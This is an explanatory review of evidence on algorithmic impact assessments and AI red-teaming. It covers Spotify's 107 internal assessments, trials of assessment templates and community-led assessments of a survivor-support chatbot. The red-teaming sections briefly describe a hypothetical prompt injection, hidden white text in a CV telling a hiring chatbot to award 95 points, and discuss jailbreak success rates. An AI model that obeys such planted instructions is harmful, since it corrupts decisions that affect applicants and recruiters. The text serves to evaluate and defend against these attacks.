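# Algorithmic impact assessments and red-teaming in AI development: what the evidence shows

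## What impact assessments and red-teaming are, and what would show that they work

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of whom an automated system could harm, how badly, and what those responsible will do about it. Ideally the review starts before anyone builds or buys the system. Red-teaming is an organised attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the failures. Impact assessments have mostly concerned software that public agencies use to make decisions about people, such as tools that score criminal defendants. Red-teaming is now most familiar from generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request.

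Regulators, researchers and AI companies recommend both impact assessments and red-teaming, but it is hard to establish whether either one reduces harm. An invented hiring system can illustrate both. Suppose a chain of shops receives 200,000 job applications a year. It buys a chatbot that reads each applicant's CV, interviews the applicant by text message and gives recruiters a score out of 100. Recruiters then telephone the top-scoring fifth.

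### How an impact assessment works

The idea of an impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must assess a proposed project's environmental effects before it goes ahead. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed something similar for public agencies that acquire decision-making software. An agency would publish a list of the systems it has or wants, assess each one for error and unfairness, plan how outside researchers could examine it once in use, and take comments from the public. People could then challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or a court.

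Reisman and colleagues wanted most of this to happen before the agency signed a contract, while officials and residents could still refuse. New Orleans shows why the timing mattered. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had given the city's police its software for free, so the city council knew little about the arrangement. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after journalists revealed it. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted assessments to cover donated systems as well as purchased ones.

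Versions differ, but most go through steps like these, applied here to the hiring chatbot:

1. Describe the system. The assessors write down what the chatbot does, what data went into it and who acts on the score. The recruiters belong in the description too, because a score that a recruiter follows blindly does more damage than one she treats as a hint.
2. List the people it affects. These include applicants who write in a second language, applicants with dyslexia, and people who drop out halfway because their phone credit has run out.
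3. Name the harms and rate them, usually by how likely, how severe and how hard to undo they are. Missing one interview is a small loss. If every shop in town uses the same chatbot, the same low score could keep someone out of work.
4. Set mitigations, the measures that should make a harm less likely or less severe. The chain could offer a telephone interview on request and have recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications.
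5. Sign off. A named manager accepts the risk that remains, or stops the purchase.
6. Review the assessment later. Reisman and colleagues suggested a new one every two years, with a lighter update where little has changed.

Much depends on who receives the result. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared assessments in five fields, including privacy, public finance and the environment, and identified ten recurring components. Their account centers on what they call a forum, a body that can judge the developer's explanation and demand changes. Without one, the manager who signs off is judging her own work. Reisman and colleagues also worried that, without oversight, an agency could tick the box and forget about it.

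### How a red-team exercise works

Red-teaming began as a war game. Early in the nineteenth century the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). American planners kept the colours in the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same work.

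Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, and a US executive order had defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found this strikingly vague. They drew up a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, which translates into roughly the following steps:

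1. Set a threat model, a statement of who might cause which failure and by what means. For the chatbot it might be an applicant who wants an undeserved score and has only a CV and a phone.
2. Recruit the testers. A company can hire specialists, pay crowdworkers, or set one language model to attack another.
3. Make the attempts, within a stated limit of time and access. One tester adds white text on a white background to a CV, telling the chatbot to award 95 points.
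4. Grade them. A person or a program decides which attempts succeeded, preferably by a rule that the team fixed beforehand.
5. Report the results to someone who can act on them.
6. Fix the failures. The chatbot's maker might strip invisible text from every CV.
7. Retest, with the original trick and with variations on it, and check that the fix has not broken anything else.

Majumdar and colleagues think that an exercise is merely performative unless the organisation tracks what the testers found, fixes it and verifies the fixes.

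The choice of testers affects what they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers on a time limit repeatedly tested harms that were easy to provoke and could leave harder ones untested. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) attributes part of the problem to confusion about the aims of testing. A company that wants to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers with few restrictions. If it wants to know whether a particular safeguard (a technical measure, such as an output filter, meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) works, it probably needs specialists and a fixed protocol.

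### What each would catch and miss

Assessors at the shop chain would probably notice the applicants with dyslexia and see that a rejected applicant has nobody to complain to. They might well ask whether a text interview predicts how a person will do behind a till. They can think of all this without using the chatbot, but they would be much less likely to think of the white text.

A red team might find the white text in an afternoon. With some persistence, it might also get the chatbot to ask a woman whether she plans to have children, or to repeat what another applicant wrote. But suppose the chatbot's scores for applicants over fifty are four points lower on average. No single conversation would look wrong, because the gap only appears across thousands of them. The testers would also be unlikely to ask whether the chain should use a chatbot for this at all. Majumdar and colleagues want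 red teams to start with that question, but they complain that current exercises concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the organisation around it.

An audit could find the four points. It checks a system or process against a stated criterion, usually once the system exists. Here, the auditor would compare scores or callback rates between groups of applicants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 guide to these terms, distinguishes these narrow bias audits from broad inspections, in which a regulator checks a whole system against the law. A bias audit needs a specific hypothesis, so finding no bias between men and women doesn't rule out bias by age or disability.

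A benchmark is narrower still. It is a fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule that anyone can run on any model, such as 500 standard CVs with an agreed ranking. Microsoft's red team says in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it tries to go beyond benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete products. Distinguishing red-teaming from auditing also matters in practice. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning that people who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit may say less about the weaknesses they know of.

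Bogen finds that people use "audit", "impact assessment" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, and suggests comparing the methods by how open the inquiry is. Her scale runs from open-ended red-teaming, the broadest, through rights assessments and bias audits to a single metric, the narrowest. She treats independence separately. A first-party check, by the organisation that makes or runs the system, can be as broad or as narrow as a third-party check by an outsider, but it gives other people less reason for confidence.

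### Local versions

Organisations carry out both practices in their own ways, without a common industry standard. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-team exercises, five of them on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and the sixth at DEF CON. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and released a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks, in only one. Definitions of red-teaming also vary by employer. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners at outsourcing firms described it as simulated attack in search of technical risks, while those at technology companies described a more interpretive practice, concerned with how a system responds and with the people using it.

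Impact assessments vary just as much. The AI Now proposal includes public comment and legal challenge, while Canadian officials fill in an online questionnaire. The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to complete a fundamental-rights assessment before first using certain high-risk systems, and requires the same of private firms that use AI to score people for credit or insurance, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). India has no statutory assessment.

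Two companies that say they have red-teamed a model may have done quite different things. Nobody can assume that a good result from one company's red-teaming applies to the other's without checking what each company did.

### Finding, change and outcome

Evidence that either practice works can come at three levels. A finding means that somebody identified a problem, a change means that the organisation altered the system or its decision, and an outcome means that real-world harm fell. For the hiring chatbot, discovering the white-text trick is a finding, and adding the filter that removes invisible text is a change. The outcome would be that honest applicants stop losing interviews to people who cheat.

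Each level can occur without the next. Watkins and colleagues point out that an impact assessment doesn't fix a harm by itself, but only supplies information that somebody else may or may not use. Facebook commissioned a human-rights assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, took actions that contradicted the recommendations. A company can also make a change that meets a requirement in form but alters nothing in practice, which is usually called symbolic compliance. For example, the shop chain might announce that a recruiter reviews every score, but give her only eight seconds for each.

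Even a change made in good faith may miss the harm, because assessors work with proxies. Watkins and colleagues warn that what an institution records as an "impact" can differ from what people actually suffer. The chain can easily count how many applicants in each age group finish the interview, but it has no figure for how being turned down by five chatbots in a month affects someone.

Outcomes are the hardest level to show, mainly for lack of a comparison. If complaints about the chatbot fell by a third in the year after the assessment, the mitigations might have worked, but the chain might also have hired fewer people that year, or applicants might have given up complaining. A medical researcher would settle such a question with a randomised trial, but companies seldom choose at random which products to assess.

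The next best method is to compare outcomes before and after a change. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a model that helps its child-protection staff decide which referrals to investigate, and researchers at Stanford later compared cases from before and after. Accuracy improved moderately for the referrals that staff chose to investigate and fell slightly for those they set aside, with no large or consistent differences between racial or age groups. The researchers left open what this meant for children's safety. The study also measured the effect of the software, not of an impact assessment. Measuring the latter would require comparing counties that assessed the software before using it with counties that did not.

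Even if such a comparison existed and showed fewer scandals in the counties with assessments, the difference could be due to those counties having more money, better lawyers or a habit of buying lower-risk products. Bias can also make red-teaming look harmful. A company with a dangerous product has more reason to test it, so heavy red-teaming may go together with more harm without causing it.

Counts of problems also mislead because they rise with effort. A team that reports forty failures may have tested a worse system than a team that reports ten, or may have spent longer testing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be for the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed under stated test conditions. The paper re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are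 inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Generation Exploitation had scored 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient 31%. But the experimenters had drawn 392 responses to each request for Generation Exploitation and graded the most promising one, while they drew only one response for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

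Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a somewhat different grader.

Grading also introduces errors. In one worked example, two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and an automatic grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the grader tends to raise false alarms on the first system and overlook real failures on the second. A drop in the attack success rate after a fix is therefore good evidence of a change only if the testers tried equally hard both times and the grader made the same kinds of mistake. Even then, the drop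 doesn't show whether anyone outside the laboratory is safer.

There was little early evidence on impact assessments. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of no published case study of the Canadian questionnaire or the AI Now process in use.

### What a clean result is worth

Testers often report that nothing went wrong, and simple arithmetic puts a limit on how much comfort to take from that. Suppose that the shop chain runs *n* test interviews, picked at random from the kind that the chatbot will really conduct, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean interviews in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

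*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, all *n* tests would pass less than one time in twenty.

So 3,000 clean interviews still allow a failure rate of one in 1,000. With 200,000 applicants a year, that could mean 200 bad interviews.

Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which no patient reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to methods, recommends the rule and also advises checking how thoroughly the investigators looked, because a trial whose doctors never ask about headaches may well record none.

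*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that refuses them all may still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or about one in 174. A model that fails on one in 1,000 has about a 59% chance of passing all 520. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100.

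These figures are generous because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent. Benchmark writers tend to produce groups of prompts from a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts to a group and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. A test that finds no failures is still informative about common failures. If testers are worried about a failure rate of one in 100, 299 independent prompts are enough, and seven of the eight test sets have that many.

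The bound does not hold against a deliberate attacker, who searches for an input that works and reuses it instead of picking inputs at random. A chatbot may pass a test on 3,000 ordinary CVs because none of them contains instructions in white text. If somebody then describes that trick on a job-seekers' forum, hundreds of applicants may copy it. Kaur makes the general point that a test without failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the test inputs can be linked to the inputs people will really send.

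Skilled red-teamers do search as an attacker would, but counting each of their attempts as a trial does not solve this problem. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial if each message is shaped by the reply to the last. A new trial requires a different tester who starts again with nothing carried over.

A red team's failure to break a model is stronger evidence of safety if the team usually breaks unsafe models and rarely breaks acceptable ones. If a team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model (90%) as against an unsafe one (10%), so a single failed campaign is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to distinguish equally well between a model failure rate of one in 1,000 and half that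 rate. If the team also breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, however, it is only one and a half times as likely to fail against an acceptable model (15%) as against an unsafe one (10%), and its failure is very weak evidence. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations. To measure real ones, a laboratory has to have its testers attack a model that it knows to be unsafe and record how often they succeed. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none of them report the success rate.

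## A streaming company's 107 impact assessments

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, August 2024) is probably the fullest published account of impact assessments inside a company. It analyses 107 assessments that product teams completed at a large audio-streaming platform, and draws on interviews with eight of the platform's employees. The paper doesn't name the company, but it is Spotify. Amar Ashar and Henriette Cramer, two of the paper's five authors, had already written about the programme in *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice*, a September 2022 post on Spotify's engineering blog.

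By the time of that post, teams had assessed more than a hundred systems in less than a year. The assessments therefore probably date from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They cover software that recommends music and podcasts, personalises the app and handles subscriptions. Some systems use only fixed rules and no AI.

### How the programme worked

Many systems, owned by different teams, determine what a Spotify listener sees. One may guess her favourite genre while another fills a particular playlist. In 2021 the company wrote a single set of requirements for all these teams but left them in charge of their own systems. It wanted them to catch problems before they affected many listeners or creators (musicians and podcasters), and to be ready for future legal requirements.

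The company trained its product teams and assigned them representatives with extra training in algorithmic harms. The training used a distinction from a 2017 talk by the researcher Kate Crawford between harms of allocation, in which a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, and harms of representation, in which it stereotypes a group in a way that further marginalizes them.

With a representative's help, product managers and engineers then filled in a template of more than two dozen questions. They described what the system did, what data it used, which other systems it depended on and who owned it. Ashar and colleagues took most of their evidence from nine further questions about risks and obstacles. These covered, for example, whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for creators or listeners, how large a gap would call for correction, what the realistic worst case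 was, and what the team would most want from an outside auditor.

The representative reviewed the answers and turned the problems into a roadmap of short-term and long-term work. The assessments did not include a full audit of each system's code or outputs. Spotify compares the assessments to maps that show where a system may need changes or further research.

Spotify's programme differed in two ways from the AI Now proposal for public agencies. First, many of its systems were already running when teams assessed them, and some were so old that the teams responsible knew little about the code. Teams asked for help earlier in development. Second, no outside body could reject an assessment. Teams shared their results across the company and Spotify consulted external advisers, but the company itself decided whether to act.

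### The harms that teams named

For recommendation systems, the most prominent worry was lost opportunity. A display of popular listening makes it hard for creators with few listeners to appear. An editor's decision to leave out certain genres can end up in code that keeps excluding them. Some teams worried about financial harm, such as an error cancelling a genuine subscriber's account or one demographic group paying more than another for the same service.

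Other teams described representational harms. A system might promote a podcast in a region where listeners find it inappropriate, or show people nothing in their own language. It might link a musician with unrelated artists. It might flag members of a particular group as suspected account abusers and make them verify their accounts again.

Teams also expected some people to get worse service. Recommendations could be less relevant in a newly opened market, where the company had little training data. Search could work less well for niche genres and for non-English descriptions.

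One example shows how much an assessment of this kind can establish. A Spotify feature automatically builds a compilation from an artist's catalogue, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. The rule is easy to defend because few people want a compilation of three songs, but a singer who has released only three doesn't get one, and listeners have one fewer way to discover her. If other parts of the app favour artists who already have many plays, she could fall further behind.

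The assessment established from the rule itself that the feature excludes her, but not how much she loses. Artists with few tracks tend to have few listeners for other reasons too, so comparing them with established artists would exaggerate the rule's effect.

A better test would compare artists just below the minimum with those who just meet it. Suppose the minimum is ten tracks. Artists with nine tracks are probably much like artists with ten, except that they have no compilation. A tenth track should itself raise plays, perhaps by a ninth. If plays rise by 40% between nine tracks and ten, the compilation probably explains most of the increase. The company could also give compilations to a random half of the artists with nine tracks and compare the two halves' plays. Ashar and colleagues report no such test. They also don't give the real minimum, the number of artists below it, or any change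 the team made to the rule.

Nearly all the harms in the study are anticipated harms of this sort. The template asked teams whether they had measured unequal outcomes, but Ashar and colleagues publish no measurements and don't count how many teams had made any. They also don't count how many of the 107 assessments named each harm, so any given harm may have come up once or fifty times. Even for new markets, they write only that listeners may have received less relevant recommendations when the service launched.

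Teams were also guessing about systems they could only partly see. A listener's recommendations depend on other systems upstream and downstream, and teams reported that they could miss harms without the whole picture. Ashar and colleagues also acknowledge that the assessments did not directly involve listeners or creators who might have experienced a harm. A musician, for example, could have told the team whether missing out on a compilation would noticeably affect her.

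The assessments still produced useful information. The people who ran the feature could write down the minimum number of tracks, which an outsider would have had trouble discovering. The harms they named didn't fit neatly into any published classification, though Crawford's came close. A list of algorithmic harms written with courts or hiring in mind would probably not include a missing playlist.

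### The changes that followed

Teams described remedies such as testing for differences between demographic groups, removing data or a feature from a model, and retraining it. They could also widen the pool of music from which a system chooses, or have human editors make some of the choices. Ashar and colleagues grouped remedies that teams had already applied with those only planned or suggested, so it is hard to tell from the list how much changed.

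They separately credit the assessment process with helping the company to:

- set up formal workstreams that led to improvements in recommendations and search;
- improve the data with which it tracks the platform's effects;
- cut its use of data to what its products actually need;
- add safety mechanisms against unintended amplification, in which a system spreads content more widely than anyone meant it to;
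- inform its work on dangerous, deceptive and sensitive content.

The third and fourth items are clearly changes, because they altered what systems did. Better tracking data helps the company find problems but doesn't fix them. Informing work on dangerous content could mean anything from a new rule to an unused memo.

The first item seems closest to an outcome, but whether it is one depends on what improved and for whom. If the new recommendations matched listeners' tastes more closely, they might have sent even more plays to famous artists. Some of the assessments mention this tension between relevance for listeners and fairness to creators.

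None of the five comes with a number, so the list could be the same whether Spotify altered five of the 107 systems or eighty. The company was well placed to count, since the roadmaps recorded what each team intended to do. A year later, someone could have marked each item as done, postponed or dropped.

The list also appears almost word for word in the 2022 post, published when the programme was less than a year old. Two years later, Ashar and colleagues add no evidence that the changes lasted or that new ones followed.

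Some of the improvements might have happened without the assessments, and the lack of a comparison group makes it impossible to tell how many. Spotify had been studying its algorithms for several years, and had published research on female artists in streaming and on podcasts that struggled to reach their audience. A team that made its recommendations fairer in 2022 could have been acting on that research, or just fixing a product that worked badly. To find out, the company could have picked half of the systems at random to assess first, and counted the fixes in both halves before assessing the rest.

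Some of the researchers who judged the programme had ties to Spotify. Ashar and another author, Renata Barreto, were working there when the study came out, and Cramer had been its director of algorithmic impact and responsibility. The company supported the research, and the interviewees were its employees, who knew their answers would help improve the programme. The researchers promised them anonymity and encouraged them to be honest, but employees may still hesitate to tell a colleague that a project is useless. Outsiders cannot check the conclusions against the assessments, which the company keeps private because of trade secrets and data privacy.

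Of the three levels of evidence, the study firmly establishes only the first, that teams produced findings, and most of those were predictions. The changes it reports are plausible, but the company is the only source for them and nobody has counted them. The study has no evidence on outcomes, so it cannot show whether any listener or musician was better off. Ashar and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they concede that assessments don't always lead to solutions and that their effects aren't always visible.

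### Why the teams struggled

The study is more convincing about what went wrong, because people who run a programme have little reason to invent faults in it.

Many teams did not know how to measure the harms they had identified. They were unsure how to test a model for fairness, and if it performed worse in one part of the world, they could not easily tell whether gaps in the data were the cause. Some systems must assemble their content within 100 milliseconds of a request, which limits the analysis a team can run. Effects that build up over years were even harder to measure.

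Even teams that had a measurement often had no baseline to compare it with and no threshold for acting on it. Suppose a team finds its recommendations are 6% less relevant for Portuguese speakers than for English speakers. Without an agreed threshold, managers could disagree about whether this is a serious problem or noise. Teams asked for acceptable limits and for dashboards that would alert them when a system crossed one.

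Inherited systems were another common problem. When a company reorganises, a team may become responsible for code that other people wrote years ago. It then has to assess a system it doesn't fully understand, sometimes without the data it needs for a test.

It was often unclear which team should fix a problem that started in one system and showed up in another. For example, a search team might find that its system ranks certain artists badly because another team's system has put them in the wrong genre. The search team could note this in its assessment, but it couldn't make the other team correct the labels. According to Ashar and colleagues, downstream teams often had little influence over upstream teams' priorities.

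Time was also a constraint, because the engineers needed for tests had products to deliver. Teams struggled to put the problems they had identified ahead of other commitments until the company made such work an official priority. Many relied on their representative to move the work forward, so a company that copied Spotify's template without the representatives might get much less out of it.

Even after training, teams often found the guidance's academic terms for harms too vague to tell them what to look for or do next. They wanted examples of colleagues who had handled a problem well, including roughly how long it took. Some asked for a specialist on their team, and others for a central group to consult. They also wanted to work with outside experts.

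Employees were less motivated when the work seemed to lead nowhere. In the interviews, those who felt they had to carry out assessments because "it's the right thing to do" were not always keen, especially if they saw the process as overhead. Specific, achievable tasks and recognition from managers kept people interested. Ashar and colleagues also recommend including the work in performance reviews. That suggestion is reasonable but not well established, because there were only eight interviews and nobody tested whether it led to more fixes.

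### Later studies inside companies

No later study appears to have analysed as many assessments inside a single company. The most similar study was at LVMH, a luxury-goods group with more than 50 business units. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review there that was planned to run from June 2024 to May 2025. Four of the authors were at Stanford University and five at LVMH. They interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents about systems that, for example, recommend products and forecast sales.

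LVMH had a charter of AI principles that applied to every unit, but the units followed it unevenly. Some included fairness measures when they evaluated their models, while others looked only at performance. Like the teams at Spotify, LVMH's staff had testing tools but didn't know which measures mattered for their own system. There was often no single route for reporting a high-risk project, and a unit that had an incident might deal with it without telling the others.

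This study involved outsiders, so it is somewhat more independent than Spotify's, but LVMH chose which systems they looked at. The researchers had no direct access to code or system data and did not measure whether the review reduced harm.

The researchers found that employees were more open when the review was presented as a way to learn, and could become defensive when it felt like an audit. This supports first-party assessments like Spotify's, because employees may admit more to a colleague than to an inspector. It is also a problem for the kind of forum that Watkins and colleagues recommend, because employees may disclose fewer problems to a body with the power to demand changes.

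In *Opportunities and challenges of multidisciplinary algorithmic impact assessments*, Becerra Sandoval, Jing and colleagues (2025) reflect on a smaller assessment project of their own. Five of the six authors were at IBM Research. They argue that assessments rely too heavily on computer science and engineering, which narrows what assessors count as part of the technology and what they accept as evidence of harm. This criticism may well apply to Spotify, where product managers and engineers answered most of the questions about their own systems. But Becerra Sandoval and colleagues also describe great difficulty in reconciling different disciplines' ways of knowing.

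The obstacles at Spotify are common elsewhere. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 report that the available guidance is too abstract. Spotify's study is not among the 161, so the review is largely separate evidence for the same problems. The counts measure how often researchers report an obstacle, not what share of companies face it.

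Deng and colleagues also found progress. Before 2023, fairness testing was mostly improvised, often by one enthusiastic employee or after a public embarrassment. More recent studies describe regular procedures and dedicated staff. Some of the problems Spotify's teams struggled with may therefore be easier for a company starting today. But studies from 2024 and 2025 still report a lack of time and priority, and most of the research concerns older kinds of machine learning, not generative AI.

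Deng and colleagues warn that new roles, committees and documents can become symbolic compliance if they don't affect product decisions. The research so far is poorly suited to detecting this, because interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues want researchers to spend long periods inside companies to see what happens to an assessment after a team fills it in.

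## Trials of assessment templates and community-led assessments

Spotify's teams used a template to identify the harms in their 107 assessments, but nobody checked whether they would have identified the same ones without it. In a few small trials that come closer to answering that question, researchers showed people a template or a finished report and asked what they thought of it, or of the product it described. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, instead organised assessments carried out by the people a system might affect.

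### Whether templates help people foresee harm

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, ran a role-play with 38 university students in March 2023. Each team of three or four had at least one student playing a machine-learning scientist, one a product manager and one a user representative. Their imaginary company had built a lifelike AI agent for video calls. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, whose users could choose the agent's characteristics, and half assessed a version that interviewed job applicants. Each team filled in one of three existing templates: Canada's for government systems, Microsoft's, or the US federal Chief Information Officers Council's. The exercise took one 80-minute class.

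Each student answered the same questions alone before and after. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Nineteen students changed their rating, and 15 of them became more concerned. Half the class changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Afterwards, several students named issues that nobody had listed before, such as job losses, and more students suggested ways to reduce a harm.

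Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and had no group without a template. Discussing a risky product with classmates for an hour might make anyone more concerned, even without a template. Teams that discussed the same product using blank paper would have shown how much the templates added.

The differences between templates are better evidence. After the exercise, five students listed stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which asks about it. Several students with the US template worried about children, and theirs was the only template with a question about under-18s. Suppose that 13 of the 38 students had Microsoft's template. If the templates made no difference, the chance that all five students would come from that group is about one in 390:

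(13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ÷ (38 × 37 × 36 × 35 × 34) ≈ 0.0026

This exaggerates the evidence, because teammates influence one another. If the five students were in only two teams, and four of the eleven teams had Microsoft's template, the chance that both teams had it is about one in nine (4/11 × 3/10). Johnson and Heidari also chose these examples after reading the answers. Still, people plausibly think of the harms a form asks about, and if so, they may overlook those it leaves out. One student complained that the Canadian template had no questions about accessibility, though Canada has since added some.

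The students assessed invented products that they knew little about. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) reports a trial on real projects. The research team first interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies. All but two confused the effects of their research on society with research ethics, such as protecting study participants' privacy. The team then worked with these researchers and 16 experts to design a "Societal Impact Assessment" template. Its 16 questions cover, for example, who might use the research, how someone could misuse it, and which harms to deal with first.

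Fifteen research interns at one company had a week to fill in the template for a project of their own. They spent an average of about 80 minutes on it, and 11 went back to it at least once. In a survey afterwards, they rated it 4.07 out of 5 for helping them identify negative effects. One intern had assumed that the technology they were developing to assist blind people could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern thought of unintended consequences, and later planned to change the design. None of the other template trials came as close to changing a real system.

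The trial had no comparison group, and nobody asked the interns to list harms before they saw the template. Their ratings therefore show that they found the template helpful, but not whether it helped them foresee more harms. As a next step, *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* suggests comparing the impact statements of researchers who use the template with those of researchers who don't.

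### Whether people would use them

All 15 interns would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed they would use it again. Some thought it was too long. One said they would fill it in if the team were going to discuss it at a meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily. Another, who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, found that most of the questions about impact did not apply, and finished in 25 minutes after writing 147 words.

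The students had a similar problem with the general-purpose video agent. The Canadian template in particular has a question about what the system is for, and they answered that it depended on the user. The problem matters more now than in 2023 because so many products are built on general-purpose models.

Both groups were less satisfied with the help they got in deciding what to do about a harm. The interns rated the template's help with preparing mitigations at 3.67. One student found Microsoft's template good at identifying harms but not very helpful on mitigation. Another noticed that the Canadian template had users report whether a procedure existed without specifying what it had to do. An organisation could therefore answer yes even if nobody followed its written procedure.

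Whether anyone reads an assessment may matter more than how the template is worded. One of the 16 experts said that assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers knew that managers and some executives would read them. This is a single anecdote, but it supports Watkins and colleagues' view that an assessment needs a forum.

### A trial with a comparison condition

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Nokia Bell Labs developed a template over five versions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They based it on the EU's AI Act, a US risk-management framework and an international standard for managing AI. They also compared it with an alternative.

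For the trial, the researchers chose an app meant to improve meetings by monitoring employees' behaviour in them. Two people who had helped develop the app responded to 32 prompts, and the researchers turned the responses into a report. They also wrote a baseline report with the usual structure of earlier assessments. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts read both reports, for up to 15 minutes each, and rated them on 12 statements.

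The readers found the new report more complete and broader than the baseline, and rated it about 4 out of 5 on each of the four design goals. They thought both reports were easy to navigate.

This is weaker evidence for the template than it seems. The readers judged a report that somebody else had filled in, so the trial could not show whether the template helps people think of harms. The baseline contained the same risks under different headings, so the trial mostly tested presentation. The baseline also left out the app's benefits, which meant it was bound to do badly on one of the 12 statements, that the report listed realistic benefits.

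There is also some doubt about who the readers were. Bogucka and colleagues describe the eight practitioners as new to the project, but the published table gives them almost exactly the same ages, degrees, specialisms and experience as the first eight people who helped to design the template. The table may be a mistake, but if it is correct, most of the readers were rating their own work.

Six of the participants wanted software to help fill in the report. Bogucka and colleagues have separately proposed a system in which a language model adds risks, mitigations and benefits to what developers write, and experts review the result. A language model can easily lengthen a list of harms, but the additions are useful only if they are realistic and somebody acts on them. A good trial would have some teams work with the model and others without it, then have judges rate the lists without knowing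 which teams had used it.

### Assessments by the people affected

Data & Society launched its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023, building on research that Watkins, Moss and others had done there. The lab objects on its website that self-reported checklists can show compliance without revealing what a system is like for the people who live with it. It has published accounts of three pilots, which covered a city's street cameras and two chatbots. Its list of projects also includes work on data centres and the use of algorithms to set wages.

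One of the chatbots, Zuzi, is meant to help survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa with legal questions, such as how to get a protection order. It ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and belonged to a non-profit then called Kwanele. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two workshops, each two hours long, with 27 people, including six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, and two police officers. In the first workshop, participants wrote stories about a character called T, who experiences violence and turns to Zuzi. This let them draw on their own experience without having to describe it directly. In the second, they tried the chatbot and wrote more scenarios to see where it might do harm.

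Many of the participants' concerns were about the circumstances in which a survivor would use Zuzi. An abuser might check her phone, notice that she was using it more, or delete her conversations. Several people in a household might share one device. Zuzi's advice to talk to someone she trusted seemed condescending to participants who knew that many survivors have nobody to trust or depend on the abuser for money. Questions that resembled a police interrogation made one participant feel judged and retraumatised.

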